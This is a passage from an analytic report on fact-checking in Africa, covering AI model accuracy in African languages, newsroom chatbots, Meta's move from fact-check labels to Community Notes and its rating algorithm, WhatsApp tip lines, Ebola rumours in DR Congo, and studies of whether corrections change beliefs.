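GPT-5.2 is about a year old. Its successors probably do better, but nobody seems to have published the same test on them. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle for this step. The researchers spent close to $400 on GPT-5.2 for roughly 59,000 verdicts, or less than a cent each. The earlier rough estimate for a human fact-check was hundreds of dollars, but that includes finding the evidence.

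Openly available models, which a team can run without paying a foreign company for each request, were much weaker. Most scored about 33% in the African languages, no better than guessing. The best, Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, reached roughly 60%. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the score of AfriqueQwen-14B, a model adapted for African languages, from 34% to 77% on the health claims. A small team could write such examples in an afternoon.

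The ten languages include some spoken in low-income countries, such as Hausa in Niger and Swahili in eastern DR Congo, but not Bambara, Lingala, Nuer or Dinka. Wolof, which had the weakest results in the health test, has about 5 megabytes of text in a large public web collection, compared with 2,400 for Swahili. Many languages of the poorest countries are closer to Wolof in the amount of text available, so teams there should expect results below these averages.

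### How the mistakes differ from those in English

Besides scoring lower, some models fail in ways that are hard to notice. Before it saw any examples, AfriqueQwen-14B scored 33.24% on the health claims in each of Amharic, Oromo, Shona, Twi and Wolof. The simplest explanation is that it gave every claim the same verdict. It did the same in English, but after it saw three examples, it scored 92% in English and only 55% in Wolof. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) also found several models strongly biased toward one verdict in some of its eight languages, none of which was native to sub-Saharan Africa. If a model is biased toward "false", an editor who tests it on ten false claims might see ten correct answers and conclude that it works.

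A model's confidence is also a poorer guide to whether its answer is correct in African languages than in English. A team could save a lot of time by accepting the answers that a model is sure of and checking only the rest. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested whether this would work in 16 African languages, using school and university exam questions and seven openly available models. When one correct and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models were more confident in the correct one 82% of the time in English and 60% of the time in the African languages. Chance would give 50%.

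Grimbly then calculated what share of African-language questions a model could answer, most confident first, before its error rate exceeded its error rate in English. The share was 7.6%. He notes that part of the gap arises because the questions are harder for the models in those languages. Confidence is also a poor guide to which answers are correct on hard English questions. The largest commercial models may judge their own answers better than these seven. But whatever the cause of the gap, a team that relies on small free models would need a person to review more than nine answers in ten.

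### Translating and drafting

Translation is the second most common use of AI among signatories. ICIR, for example, built NativeAI because its fact-checking desk had difficulty with transcription and translation and had started paying people for the work, its director, Dayo Aiyetan, said at the launch. Machine translation could let a newsroom publish a fact-check in six languages on the same day.

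The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compares model results on seven language tasks across 14 African languages and finds translation the hardest, with Swahili well ahead of the other languages. In a fact-check, a lost "not" turns a correction into an endorsement, so a native speaker needs to read every translation. This takes time, though less than translating from scratch, and a team without a Songhay speaker cannot safely publish AI translations into Songhay.

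Drafting is already easy to automate. ChatJourno, a Nigerian assistant for newsrooms, rewrites and summarizes text, and its co-founder says it cuts the time needed to write a story from 30–60 minutes to 5–10 minutes (interviews in Elega, Mohammed and Babatunde, 2026, *Multi-Method Analysis of Locally Built Artificial Intelligence Models Designed for Journalists*). Even if that is right, saving 50 minutes would shorten a 13-hour check by only about 6%.

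### Which steps get faster

Nobody seems to have timed fact-checkers with and without these tools. In *Building AI That Knows Africa*, Glory Ebube Nwankwo, a media researcher at CJID, told Ismail that monitoring by hand sometimes took days before the organization had its tool. She works for the organization that built it, but a time saving of that size is most believable for monitoring.

Suppose that a 13-hour check consists of 8.5 hours of monitoring, searching, reading and writing, and 4.5 hours of phone calls, local enquiries and editing. These figures are invented. If software halves the first part, a check takes 8.75 hours, and the team's eight checkers complete about 36 a week instead of 24. They would then cover 20% of the 180 weekly claims, the same share as before AI fakes raised the number from 120. On these assumptions, AI tools would only just offset the extra claims that AI creates.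 If the software did the first part instantly, the team would complete about 71 checks a week and cover 40% of claims.

The other 4.5 hours are harder to shorten. Software can't make a millers' association reply sooner, so AI tools reduce delay less than they reduce working time. In South Sudan, a fact-checker has to know which chief or clinic worker will speak honestly about a clash, and that source may talk only to someone they have met. Editors could use a model to catch errors in a draft, but one of them still has to approve the verdict in the organization's name and defend it in court or to an angry ministry. Care matters because, according to ChatJourno's co-founder, if a well-known Nigerian site publishes a mistake, 20 or 30 other newsrooms may copy it within ten minutes.

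Price and dependence on foreign companies limit what small teams can adopt. ChatJourno's co-founder put the cost of a commercial model for his tool at about $490 a month. That is nearly $5,900 a year, more than a quarter of the budget of any organization in the IFCN survey's lowest budget band (under $20,000). ChatVE, a Nigerian tool that checked claims in threads on X, had to move to its own website when X changed its prices for developers.

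### Chatbots that answer the public

Dubawa launched a WhatsApp chatbot in May 2024. Users can type a claim to get a verdict or report one for staff to check. The chatbot draws on Dubawa's archive and a limited list of trusted sites, and gives published fact-checks priority over news reports that contradict them. The developers cut the response time from about 15 seconds to 5, according to Dubawa. At the launch, CJID showed that the chatbot correctly answered that the Emir of Kano had been reinstated hours earlier, while Meta's assistant did not, allAfrica reported. General chatbots now search the web too, so this advantage has largely disappeared.

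By July 2026 the chatbot had handled more than 6,000 claims and had users in over 32 African countries, its developers told Ismail. That is about eight claims a day since the launch, in a region where Nigeria alone has 148 million internet subscriptions. Early on, Dubawa named low engagement and the lack of local languages as problems. It doesn't seem to have published an accuracy figure.

The closest thing to an independent test is a study by Elega and colleagues, in which 15 Nigerian journalists tried four local tools in mid-2025. Dubawa's chatbot did best. Its answers were mostly accurate, but it tended to give generic replies when a claim was new or oddly worded. MyAIFactChecker, from the non-profit FactCheck Africa, checked many claims successfully but failed on the death of the filmmaker Kayode Peters, which major newspapers had already reported. ChatJourno's information stopped at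 June 2024. The journalists couldn't get into ChatVE because it asked them to request a demonstration, which they never received. The study doesn't count right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often each tool worked.

Fact-checkers in the Arab world have jointly built a chatbot that verifies claims and helps trace their sources, according to D+C. Sharing makes sense for them because Arabic is spoken in many countries, repression keeps most of the teams small, and a pooled archive gives each team more past checks to match new claims against. No figures on the chatbot's users or accuracy appear to be public.

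### Could a chatbot replace the fact-checker?

The case for letting a capable model answer the public directly is stronger than many fact-checkers admit. A model replies in seconds, costs almost nothing per answer and never has a backlog. For most claims, the fair comparison is with no answer. The invented team leaves 96 claims unanswered every week. GPT-5.2 judged African-language claims with about 80% accuracy, and a chatbot that judged the 96 claims equally well would get about 77 right and 19 wrong.

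That 80% applies only when the chatbot has the right document, and for a fresh rumour there usually isn't one. Full Fact found that after an attack on a train at Huntingdon, Britain, in November 2025, both X's chatbot Grok and the AI summaries in Google Lens wrongly identified fake images as showing the real attack, even though it was an English-language event with reporters at the scene. For a clash in Jonglei or Ituri, the first material online may be the fake, and a chatbot that searches the web could cite it as evidence.

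Whether 77 right answers justify 19 wrong ones depends on which claims the tool gets wrong. Labelling a genuine Ebola warning false could kill someone, while a wrong verdict on a footballer's transfer does no harm. Errors in private chats are also hard to correct. A fact-checking organization that makes a mistake publishes a correction, but no one else sees what a chatbot told one person on WhatsApp, and that person may forward it to a family group as proof. Newer models will make fewer mistakes, but people may then be less likely to question the ones that remain.

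The share of signatories who expect AI to take the lead in fact-checking within three years fell from 12.9% in the 2024 survey to 5.8% in the 2025 survey, while 73% expect it to play a supporting role. Signatories have an interest in that answer, but the evidence on verdicts supports them for new claims. Models judge claims well when a person has already established and published the facts, so a chatbot would become less accurate as the organizations that supply its evidence closed.

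A chatbot delivers answers better than a website when somebody has already checked the claim. When nobody has, it is safer for the chatbot to say so and pass the claim to staff. Dubawa's tool has the reporting feature and already shows fact-checkers which claims people are asking about. A small team could read every claim at a rate of eight a day.

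## From fact-check labels to user-written notes on Meta's platforms

Few people who see a false post go on to visit a fact-checker's website or ask a chatbot about it. Meta's fact-checking program puts the verdict on the post itself, so a correction can reach people who never looked for one. In 2025, Meta ended the program in the United States and replaced it with Community Notes, which users write and rate. The program still runs elsewhere, but Meta wants notes to replace it there too. For a small team in Lagos or Kinshasa, that change would affect how many people see its work.

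### From the queue to the label

Only accredited fact-checkers can join the program, which outside Europe means IFCN signatories. They work from a queue of suspicious posts. Meta's software fills the queue using signals such as how fast a post is spreading and whether users have flagged it as false, according to the company's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for July to December 2025. Fact-checkers can also add posts they find, and they choose which ones to check. The queue is far too long for them. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, repeats in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) its earlier finding that fact-checkers never review the overwhelming majority of queued posts.

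After checking a post, a partner writes an article about it and chooses a rating. Meta's software does the rest:

| Rating | What users see | Distribution of the post |
|---|---|---|
| False or Altered | A notice on the post, with more context | Cut sharply |
| Partly False | A notice on the post, with more context | Cut by less |
| Missing Context | A notice on the post, with more context | Not cut |
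| Satire or True | On Facebook, the fact-check article below the post | Not cut |

Meta also warns people who are about to share a labeled post and notifies those who already have. It temporarily stops recommending accounts that keep sharing False or Altered material and bars them from advertising or earning money. Meta rejects advertisements that contain rated material, so fact-checkers can act against scams like the Nigerian ones that used Tony Elumelu's face.

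The program exempts opinions and anything politicians say. If Kenya's deputy president had posted his maize claims on Facebook, Africa Check could have published the same verdicts, but Meta would not have labeled the post. Partners also can't rate an AI-made picture as inauthentic if it already carries one of Meta's AI labels.

### One rating, many posts

Meta's software looks for posts that are identical or almost identical to one that a partner has rated, and gives them the same label and cut in distribution. This copy matching requires no extra work from the fact-checkers. In the EU, Meta labeled over 17 million Facebook posts and over 280,000 Instagram posts in the second half of 2025. It used over 120,000 articles to label the Facebook posts, an average of about 140 posts per article. A few viral hoaxes probably account for most of the total.

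The 120,000 articles also suggest that fact-checks stay useful for a long time. Ryan counted about 38,000 tagged fact-checks worldwide in the first five months of 2025, so Meta's European partners can hardly have written three times as many in six months. Many of the articles must be old ones that still match posts in circulation. This is valuable for recycled footage. When somebody reposts a flood photograph that a partner rated two years ago, Meta can label it almost immediately instead of days later.

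Stephan Mündges (2026), who coordinates the European Fact-Checking Standards Network, writes in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that 49.34 million items were labeled in the EU in 2025. Meta reported over 24 million Facebook posts for the first half of the year, according to a submission to the Oversight Board by AFP (2025). With the second half, that makes a little over 41 million, which is less than Mündges's figure. The likeliest explanation is that his figure counts a post once in each country where it was seen. In the second-half report, the country figures for Facebook add up to about 22 million, 5 million more than the stated total.

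If each of the hypothetical team's 24 weekly checks led to labels on 140 posts over half a year, one week's work would produce about 3,400 labels. A team in a poorer country should expect fewer labels per check, since Facebook had about 263 million monthly users in the EU and more people there can repost a false claim. How many fewer is unknown, because Meta reports the European figures under an EU code and no equivalent for any African country seems to be public.

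Reworded versions of a claim can escape copy matching, so a partner may have to find and rate many of them individually, though one article can cover them all.

### How much a label slows a false story

Meta counts how often people start to share a labeled post and then stop. On Facebook in the second half of 2025, the rate ranged from 29% in Romania to 62% in Portugal, excluding tiny Liechtenstein. Some of these people would have stopped without the label, and Meta doesn't say how often people abandon sharing an ordinary post, so the percentages overstate the label's effect by an unknown amount.

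A better test would compare labelled stories with similar false stories that got no label. *Fact-Checking and Misinformation* (Cagé, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) draws this comparison from stories considered at AFP. One of the researchers worked as a fact-checker on AFP's French desk for 18 months from December 2021 and recorded the stories that colleagues proposed at daily editorial meetings. AFP checked some and left others unchecked, for instance because the evidence was inconclusive or time was short. The records covered 944 false or doubtful stories, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception.

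The researchers compared how circulation changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. In an invented example, both kinds of story get 100 shares a day before the date of the fact-check. Afterward, the unchecked stories fall to 50 because people lose interest, and the checked ones fall to 46. The estimated effect of the fact-check is the 4-share difference, which is 8% of the 50 shares expected without it.

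Cagé and colleagues found that fact-checks reduced circulation by about 8%, with the entire effect coming from stories that AFP had rated "False". Milder ratings had no measurable effect. After a fact-check, users deleted posts from the story more than twice as often, and those whose posts appeared in a checked story became less likely to share misinformation later. Part of the effect therefore comes from users changing their behavior rather than from Meta showing their posts to fewer people.

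The comparison depends on the unchecked stories being similar to the checked ones. A story that AFP dropped for lack of evidence may have been vaguer or partly true, and so may have spread differently. The study also covers only one large agency in a rich country, and African partners may work more slowly or check claims that spread in other ways.

An 8% reduction looks small compared with people abandoning around half of their attempts to share. If the 8% refers to a story's whole circulation, late labels could explain much of the difference. A claim that fades quickly has reached most of its audience before the fact-check appears, so even a label that stopped all further sharing could prevent little of its spread. In that case, labels work well but arrive late, and faster checking would make each one more useful. If the 8% refers only to circulation after the label appears, labels are weak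 and faster checking would help much less.

### How Community Notes chooses a note

Community Notes began on Twitter, now X, under the name Birdwatch. A contributor writes a short note on a post and links to a source. Other contributors rate the note, and software determines whether the public sees it. Meta built its version from X's published code. Its contributors must be over 18, have an account more than six months old and confirm their identity with a phone number or a second login step. Meta then admits them gradually and at random from a waiting list.

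The software does not simply count votes. It fits a model to the ratings:

rating ≈ overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

On X, a "helpful" rating counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The rater intercept is higher for people who call most notes helpful. The rater factor places each person on a scale between two camps, and the note factor measures how much more one camp likes the note than the other. The note intercept is the approval left after the model accounts for generous raters and loyalty to a camp. In X's code, the basic cut-off for showing a note has been an intercept of 0.40, though the company has added many other rules. Meta told the Oversight Board that it could not give an exact number of ratings because its algorithm is too complex.

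In an invented case, the overall mean is 0.4, every rater intercept is 0, and ten people rate two notes. Eight of them belong to one camp, with a factor of 1, and two to the other, with a factor of −1. All ten find the first note helpful. Its intercept is 0.6 and its factor is 0, since 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 for everybody, and the software shows it. Only the eight find the second note helpful. The model fits these ratings with an intercept of 0.1 and a factor of 0.5:

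- larger camp: 0.4 + 0.1 + (1 × 0.5) = 1
- smaller camp: 0.4 + 0.1 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0

The intercept of 0.1 is far below the 0.40 threshold, so the note stays hidden even though 80% of raters approved of it. The system's main attraction in a polarized country is that a majority can't publish a note just by outnumbering the other side. But one side can block an accurate note by refusing to approve it.

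### One axis and too few raters

The software has no information about politics. It finds whichever division among contributors best explains their past ratings, which may not be the division that matters. An expert who advised the Oversight Board gave the example of a country with a strong liberal-conservative divide whose contributors happen to rate notes according to their own support for a football star. The software would then look for agreement between the player's fans and critics.

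X's version uses a single scale, and Meta has given no sign that its own differs. This is risky in countries divided by party, ethnicity, religion and language at once. Suppose that 20 people rate a note, ten from each of two parties, and that one rater from each party belongs to a small ethnic group. The note repeats a false accusation against that group, and everyone except its two members rates the note helpful. If the software's scale separates the parties, approval is 90% on both sides, so the software calculates an intercept of 0.5 and publishes the note. If the scale separated the small group from everyone else, the intercept would be 0.1 and the note would stay hidden. The Board received some evidence of this majority effect from India, but too little to show how common it is. Experts also told the Board that nothing technical prevents Meta from using several scales at once.

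A shortage of raters causes a different problem. X's software pulls a note's intercept toward zero when the note has few ratings, so that two or three friends can't publish one. In a simplified version, with an invented constant of 5, unanimous approval gives:

intercept = 0.6 × number of ratings ÷ (number of ratings + 5)

Two ratings give 0.17 and ten give exactly 0.40, so a note needs at least ten approving raters and no opponents. Suppose a country has 1,000 active contributors, and one in 50 of those who can read a note will rate it. If 800 read English and 100 read Luo, an English note gets 16 ratings and can appear, while a Luo note gets two and cannot, however good it is.

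At the time of the Board's opinion, Meta's notes worked only in English, Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Portuguese. English, French and Portuguese are official languages across much of Africa, but the notes did not work in Swahili, Hausa, Amharic or Arabic. Meta expected to start adding more languages in early 2026.

Small pools of raters are also easier to manipulate. Research on X cited by the Oversight Board found that if 5% to 20% of raters act in bad faith, they can suppress helpful notes that they target. In a pool of 16, that is one to three people. An army's media unit could quickly supply them if its accounts were old enough and had cleared the waiting list.

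### How Meta changed course

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would end fact-checking in the United States. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said that fact-checkers had been "too politically biased", but Indicator points out that he gave no evidence. AFP, a paid partner in the program, rejects the accusation and notes that independent assessors review its work for the IFCN. Meta says in *Community Notes* that it doesn't think it should be the arbiter of truth. It tested user-written notes in March 2025 and introduced them formally in April, according to Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*.

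The American decision already affects readers in Africa. Mündges writes that notes approved in the United States don't appear for users elsewhere, and that Meta discourages partners in other countries from labeling posts by foreign publishers. A false health claim from an American page can therefore reach Nigerians without a note or a label.

In November 2025, Meta asked the Oversight Board which countries it should leave out when it took notes abroad. The Board received 23 public comments, none of them from sub-Saharan Africa, although some Africans took part in its round-table discussions. Meta had little data to offer, so the Board relied mostly on research about X. It recommended that Meta:

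- keep notes out of countries in crisis or protracted conflict
- leave out repressive countries until it can prove that contributors' identities are safe
- leave out, at first, countries with a history of large coordinated disinformation networks
- leave out countries with persistent obstacles to internet access
- wait where it can't support the languages people use
- take extreme care where the divisions behind political violence don't fit a single scale
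- hold notes back before major elections if its safeguards aren't good enough

The Board gave more weight to factors that could make notes harmful, for example by exposing a dissident, than to factors that would only make them ineffective.

### Applying the criteria in Africa

The Board named no African country, but it is fairly clear how its criteria apply to some of them. The war in the east is enough for DR Congo to fail them. Journalists there face detention and threats, and people in Goma who write notes about the M23 rebels could face the same if anyone identified them. Meta's six languages also exclude Lingala, Swahili and Tshiluba.

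Kenya is harder to judge. It has a strong civil society and a large fact-checking community, but it votes in August 2027, and at least one person was already using AI to imitate ordinary citizens online ahead of that election. The post-election violence in 2007 and 2008 followed ethnic lines, and party alliances have shifted at almost every election since. A scale based on party could therefore easily miss ethnic divisions. Following the Board's advice would probably mean waiting until after the vote.

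Ghana looks like the best of the three countries for a pilot. The losing candidate conceded quickly in 2024, the next general election is not due until 2028, and English is the official language. A pilot there would leave out people who post mainly in Twi or Ewe, but it could produce the African evidence that the Board lacked.

Many of the poorest countries resemble DR Congo more than Ghana. If Meta followed the Oversight Board's advice, they would avoid the risks of notes but depend on fact-checkers for any correction. But Meta has not promised to keep paying fact-checkers in countries it leaves out of notes. It told the Board only that its list of countries with fact-checking partners is "subject to change periodically". The worst outcome for a country like South Sudan would be to have neither system.

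### The Latin American test

On September 9, 2026, Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries, from Mexico to Argentina. Users there can sign up as contributors, but during the test the public will see no notes and independent fact-checking will continue unchanged, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America*. Meta hopes notes will eventually end the need for the fact-checking program in the region, but it gave no timeline. The next day, the Oversight Board urged the company not to treat notes as a direct replacement, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

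The list of countries suggests that Meta does not intend to follow the Board's criteria closely. It includes Nicaragua and Venezuela, whose governments jail critics, and Colombia, which has armed conflict in several regions. Meta could reply that a test with no public notes isn't a rollout. That addresses the concern about misleading notes but not the one about contributors, because Meta collects data on them from the day they enrol.

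Mündges objects that Meta hasn't said what would count as success. It has published no targets for the share of notes that must appear, how quickly they must appear in an election week, or how many viral falsehoods they must cover. Without such targets, Meta can declare the test a success whatever the results.

Meta's September plans covered no African country, though the company still intends to introduce user-written notes worldwide. Indicator confirmed that Meta had renewed many of its contracts with fact-checking partners outside the United States, often for less money, but only to the end of 2026.

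### Labels and notes compared

Each side has figures that seem to settle the matter, but the figures count different things.

A Meta spokesperson told Indicator that the company now labels twice as many posts a day in the United States with notes as it did under the old fact-checking program. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's other numbers. Meta has published a little over 50,000 notes in about 17 months, or roughly 100 a day. If each note covers one post, the old American program would have labeled only about 50 posts a day, whereas the same program in the EU labels more than 100,000 a day. The current daily rate may be well above the average, but not by enough to explain the difference. Meta may be comparing notes with individual fact-checks and leaving out the copies of a post that were labeled because of each fact-check.

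Mündges compares the 50,000 American notes with the 49.34 million European labels, a ratio of almost one to a thousand. He coordinates a network whose members Meta pays, so he has an interest in the result, but he acknowledges that the EU is a bigger market. The larger problem is that he compares notes with labeled copies. Comparing the notes with the 120,000 articles behind the European labels would give a ratio of about one to two and a half, which is also rough because many of the articles are probably old.

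So most of the difference comes from copy matching. Mündges says that contributors must write and rate a separate note for each copy of a post. The Oversight Board's long description of Meta's system doesn't mention matching either. X, by contrast, has for several years shown notes about an image on other posts with the same image. Meta could presumably do the same, since it already has the software. Notes would then lose much of their disadvantage in volume.

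Indicator instead measured the share of posts known to be false that carry a note, using posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of the Instagram posts had a note, compared with 20.5% of the X posts. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Under Meta's old program, any of the Instagram posts that AFP rated would have carried a label. Because AFP chose the posts, the test doesn't measure how often notes appear on the many posts that only users noticed, and it covers Instagram but not Facebook. It does show that fact-checkers and user-written notes mostly correct different posts. Indicator's writer discloses that he directed the IFCN when Meta's program began in 2016 and helped to set it up.

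Other evidence suggests that notes do worst on the most contentious claims. During the 2024 riots in Southport, Britain, five prominent accounts that spread false claims published 1,060 posts on X, which drew more than 430 million views. Only one of the posts received a note. In another study that the Oversight Board cites, 74% of misleading posts with an accurate proposed note never displayed it. If the same pattern held in an African election, false claims about the vote count would go without notes while harmless celebrity stories received them.

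Estimates of how long notes take to appear vary widely. Of the notes proposed on X up to January 2025, 8.3% were published, after an average of 26 hours. Another analysis puts the average at 65.7 hours after the original post. LatamChequea (2025), a network of Latin American fact-checkers, gives 14 days. The first two figures are shorter than the four days Africa Check needed to correct the forged notice about polling stations in 2022, but they cover only the notes that were published, mostly on easier subjects.

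### What notes could do that fact-checkers can't

Meta lets contributors add notes to politicians' posts and to opinions, which fact-checkers can't get labeled. In Cameroon and Mali, where fact-checkers have said they avoid the government or the army for their own safety, an anonymous contributor could in principle challenge a minister's post with a link to the budget. The Oversight Board took this possibility seriously, on the condition that Meta can protect contributors. That condition is hard to meet, because a government that can't find the author may still punish whoever it suspects. Meta has also not published a policy on police requests for contributors' data.

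Notes also leave less power with Meta and its partners. A note adds information without reducing the post's distribution, so a wrong note harms a truthful speaker less than a wrong rating does. Some studies have found that people trust notes more than fact-checkers' warnings, and that the combined judgment of ordinary people can nearly match that of professionals. Other research found crowds less accurate. Notes seem to work when they appear. One study of X found that a note cut resharing by 62%, a result AFP cites in its submission even though it prefers fact-checking.

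The other argument for user-written notes is scale. Meta has signed up more than 1.4 million contributors in the United States, where more than 200 million people saw a note in July 2026. Only about 50,000 notes have been published in total, so many must be on posts with huge audiences. No fact-checking organization in a poorer country could recruit on that scale. In a country with no fact-checkers, even a few accurate notes would be an improvement.

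Notes depend on someone having established the facts. Professional fact-checkers are the third most used source in notes worldwide, according to one study the Board reviewed. If fact-checking organizations closed, contributors would have less to link to, and the loss would be greatest where independent media are already scarce. Notes also can't appear on advertisements, and many of the Nigerian deepfakes that fact-checkers have described were paid advertisements. A switch to notes would remove the one rule that lets a fact-checker's rating block such ads.

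### AI note writers and fact-checkers as contributors

X has begun to let AI programs write notes. Mündges reports figures from Indicator showing that eight of them wrote 50.3% of the notes visible on the platform in the first three weeks of May 2026. Meta doesn't plan to allow this. Its contributors may use AI to help write a note, but a person has to submit it. The Oversight Board worries that AI writers trained on similar data would produce similar notes and crowd out minority views, and that propagandists could tune a model to subtly favour their side.

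AI writers could help with languages that have few contributors by drafting notes in Hausa or Amharic, for example, from published fact-checks. Models are best at this kind of work, applying evidence that somebody else has gathered. They wouldn't solve the shortage of raters, because in the simplified example a note in Luo needs ten approving readers whether a person or a program wrote it. Programs could supply the missing ratings too, but their agreement wouldn't show that people who usually disagree had found the note helpful.

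AFP proposes that fact-checkers write notes, which Meta would publish faster than other notes, and verify notes written by users. AFP previously reviewed some users' notes for Twitter during the Birdwatch period. The European network has suggested a similar fast track, in which the votes of accredited fact-checkers could count for more.

A fast lane for fact-checkers would help most in countries with few contributors, because a note from Dubawa or 211 Check could appear without waiting for ten raters. But it would give up part of the appeal of notes, since no single organization is meant to decide which ones appear. Such a note would be close to the old label, except that Meta would not reduce the post's distribution. Without copy matching, the fact-checker would also have to attach the note to every copy of the post by hand.

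## WhatsApp, radio and whether corrections change beliefs

Meta can't attach fact-checkers' verdicts to false WhatsApp messages because encryption lets only the people in a chat read them. It has limited how often people can forward messages and marks those they have forwarded many times. Radio talk and market gossip don't carry fact-checkers' verdicts either. People who receive false claims through these channels get a correction only if they ask for it, sign up for it or hear it from someone they already listen to.

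### What happens to a message sent to a tip line

People who doubt a message can forward it to a tip line, a WhatsApp number or chatbot that a fact-checking organization advertises. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (Shahi and Hale, 2025) examines the tip lines of six Indian organizations. If the organization has checked the claim before, the sender gets the fact-check at once. If not, a fact-checker decides whether the message contains anything to test and, if so, checks it like any other claim and replies. New claims generally took a couple of days. The sender then has to post the answer in the group where the claim appeared. This step is important because research that Shahi and Hale cited found that people often passed on a correction when it came from someone close to them.

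The volumes were small. Shahi and Hale analyzed 580 text messages sent by 451 people over three months in English, Hindi and Telugu. About two-thirds were out of scope or lacked the information needed for a check, leaving roughly 200 verdicts, or about two a day across six organizations. The sample excludes images, audio, other languages and organizations that didn't share data, so the true traffic was larger. But even a hundred times as many people would have been about 0.01% of India's 400 million WhatsApp users. Dubawa's chatbot, at about eight claims a day, suggests that use is also low in West Africa.

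Tip lines may be more useful for hearing about claims than for correcting them. Research cited by Shahi and Hale found that much content reaches tip lines before it appears in large public WhatsApp groups, which gives fact-checkers a head start if someone is paid to read the messages. In 2024 Meta was reducing its payments to news organizations that check claims on WhatsApp, three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information. Two of them said this would leave fewer fact-checkers monitoring election discussions in a year when about half the world's population was due to vote. The size of the cuts and their effect on African organizations don't seem to be public.

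### Corrections for people who didn't ask

Fact-checkers can also send corrections to subscribers. In Zimbabwe, the civic group Kubatana had over 27,000 WhatsApp subscribers in 2020, spread over 133 broadcast lists of up to 256 people each. WhatsApp's newer channels, one-way feeds that anyone can follow, remove the need for so many lists. Africa Check and the audio firm Volume make a podcast, *What's Crap on WhatsApp?*, in which two presenters debunk three viral claims every two weeks. Listeners receive it as an audio file, which they can forward as easily as the rumours it corrects.

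Newsrooms can carry corrections to people who would never subscribe. Nyariki reports that PesaCheck trains and mentors partners through its African Fact-Checking Alliance and helps smaller newsrooms set up their own fact-checking desks. Radio seems the most promising partner because of its large audience. A station can broadcast in the local language, and its listeners don't need mobile data or the ability to read. But fact-checkers rarely learn who heard the correction, and a phone-in caller can repeat the rumour minutes later.

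### Ebola in DR Congo, 2026

Congolese authorities declared an Ebola outbreak in the eastern province of Ituri on May 15, 2026, after the rare Bundibugyo type of the virus had spread unnoticed for weeks. By June 4 the health minister had counted 381 confirmed cases and 63 deaths, Kabumba and Adetayo (2026) report in *As Ebola spreads in Congo*. Many residents dismissed the news as a "Western conspiracy", and some people attacked health workers.

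One widely shared video showed a woman saying that Ebola existed only on social media and in the international press. It had more than 41,000 likes on X, according to allAfrica's *Namibia* (2026), a report from the newspaper New Era. Online and in village squares, some people blamed witchcraft for sudden deaths, and others thought the outbreak was a hoax to attract foreign aid. None of these claims needed AI. They closely resembled the rumours about COVID-19, so they were predictable.

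The authorities answered with an online campaign, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026), a Radio France Internationale report. One weakness of such a campaign in eastern DR Congo is that news in Goma moves mainly through WhatsApp groups and markets. Another is that it comes from the government. Participants at the 2026 Africa Facts Summit said that people tend to suspect government bodies of acting for their own benefit, D+C reports. An official denial is therefore unlikely to persuade someone who thinks officials invented Ebola for money.

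Local people had better access. In Bunia, the capital of Ituri, the journalist Vérité Johnson started a programme on Radio Télévision Mont Bleu to answer rumours about the virus. In Goma, women and young people did the same work, according to *In Goma bestrijden vrouwen en jongeren de misinformatie over ebola* in the Belgian magazine MO*. Such outreach is slow, but unlike a broadcast, a volunteer at a market stall or a clinic door can hear an objection and answer it.

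The role of fact-checking organizations is harder to trace, because none seems to have published how many Ebola claims it checked or how many people in Ituri saw the results. Esdras Tsongo of Eleza Fact, the Congolese IFCN signatory, had already warned the 2025 summit that Ebola returns to the country almost every year and that misinformation about it can be deadly.

The effect of all this work is therefore unknown. Kabumba and Adetayo describe the Bunia programme as a vital tool for winning over some residents, but listeners were also seeing neighbours fall ill and health teams arrive, and either could have changed their minds. The death toll had reached 115 by June 12, but it can't show whether the programme worked because nobody knows how many people would have died without it. A station could learn more at little cost by starting such a programme in some districts a few weeks before others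 and asking people in both what they believe about the disease.

### What people believe after a correction

The experiments on corrections come from countries richer than DR Congo. None of those described here took place in a low-income country.

Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, tested 22 fact-checks at the same time in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The corrections reduced belief in the false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, which far more than offset the increase of less than 0.07 points from seeing the claims. The result is encouraging for Nigeria and South Africa, but participants in such experiments see the corrections because researchers show them.

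*Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* (Porter, Velez and Wood, 2023) found a smaller effect than the earlier four-country study. The researchers showed false claims about vaccines to 10,600 people in countries including Nigeria, India, Indonesia and South Africa, with or without a fact-check from an IFCN signatory. Corrections raised the accuracy of beliefs by 0.16 on a four-point scale, or about 5% of the scale's range, compared with about 15% in the four-country study. Beliefs about vaccines may have been harder to correct because many people had probably formed firm views by mid-2021, though the two studies also differed in method.

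Outside a survey, the first difficulty is getting people to pay attention to fact-checks. Jeremy Bowles, Kevin Croke and three co-authors worked with Africa Check on a six-month experiment in South Africa, which they discuss in *Mercury Project Spotlight*, an interview published by the research network EGAP. They recruited Facebook users who also used WhatsApp, and 4,543 people completed the final survey. A control group received nothing, while the others got three fact-checks every two weeks, either as short texts or in one of three versions of a podcast. Most of them also took monthly quizzes about the fact-checks and were paid more for correct answers.

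Among people who got these quizzes, the chance of answering a question about a recent fact-check correctly rose from 40% to 50%. They also became slightly better at telling true stories from false ones that Africa Check hadn't covered, by 0.06 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. People whose quizzes were about popular culture improved very little. The participants were young, mostly urban and willing to join a study on misinformation, so the general public would probably pay even less attention.

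The format also mattered. Short texts did at least as well as most of the podcasts, as did a version of the podcast in which the presenters sympathized with people's fears for their families. Participants clicked on only about 11% of the links in the texts. Most people who receive only a headline and a link will therefore not read the fact-check, so fact-checkers should put the verdict in the message itself.

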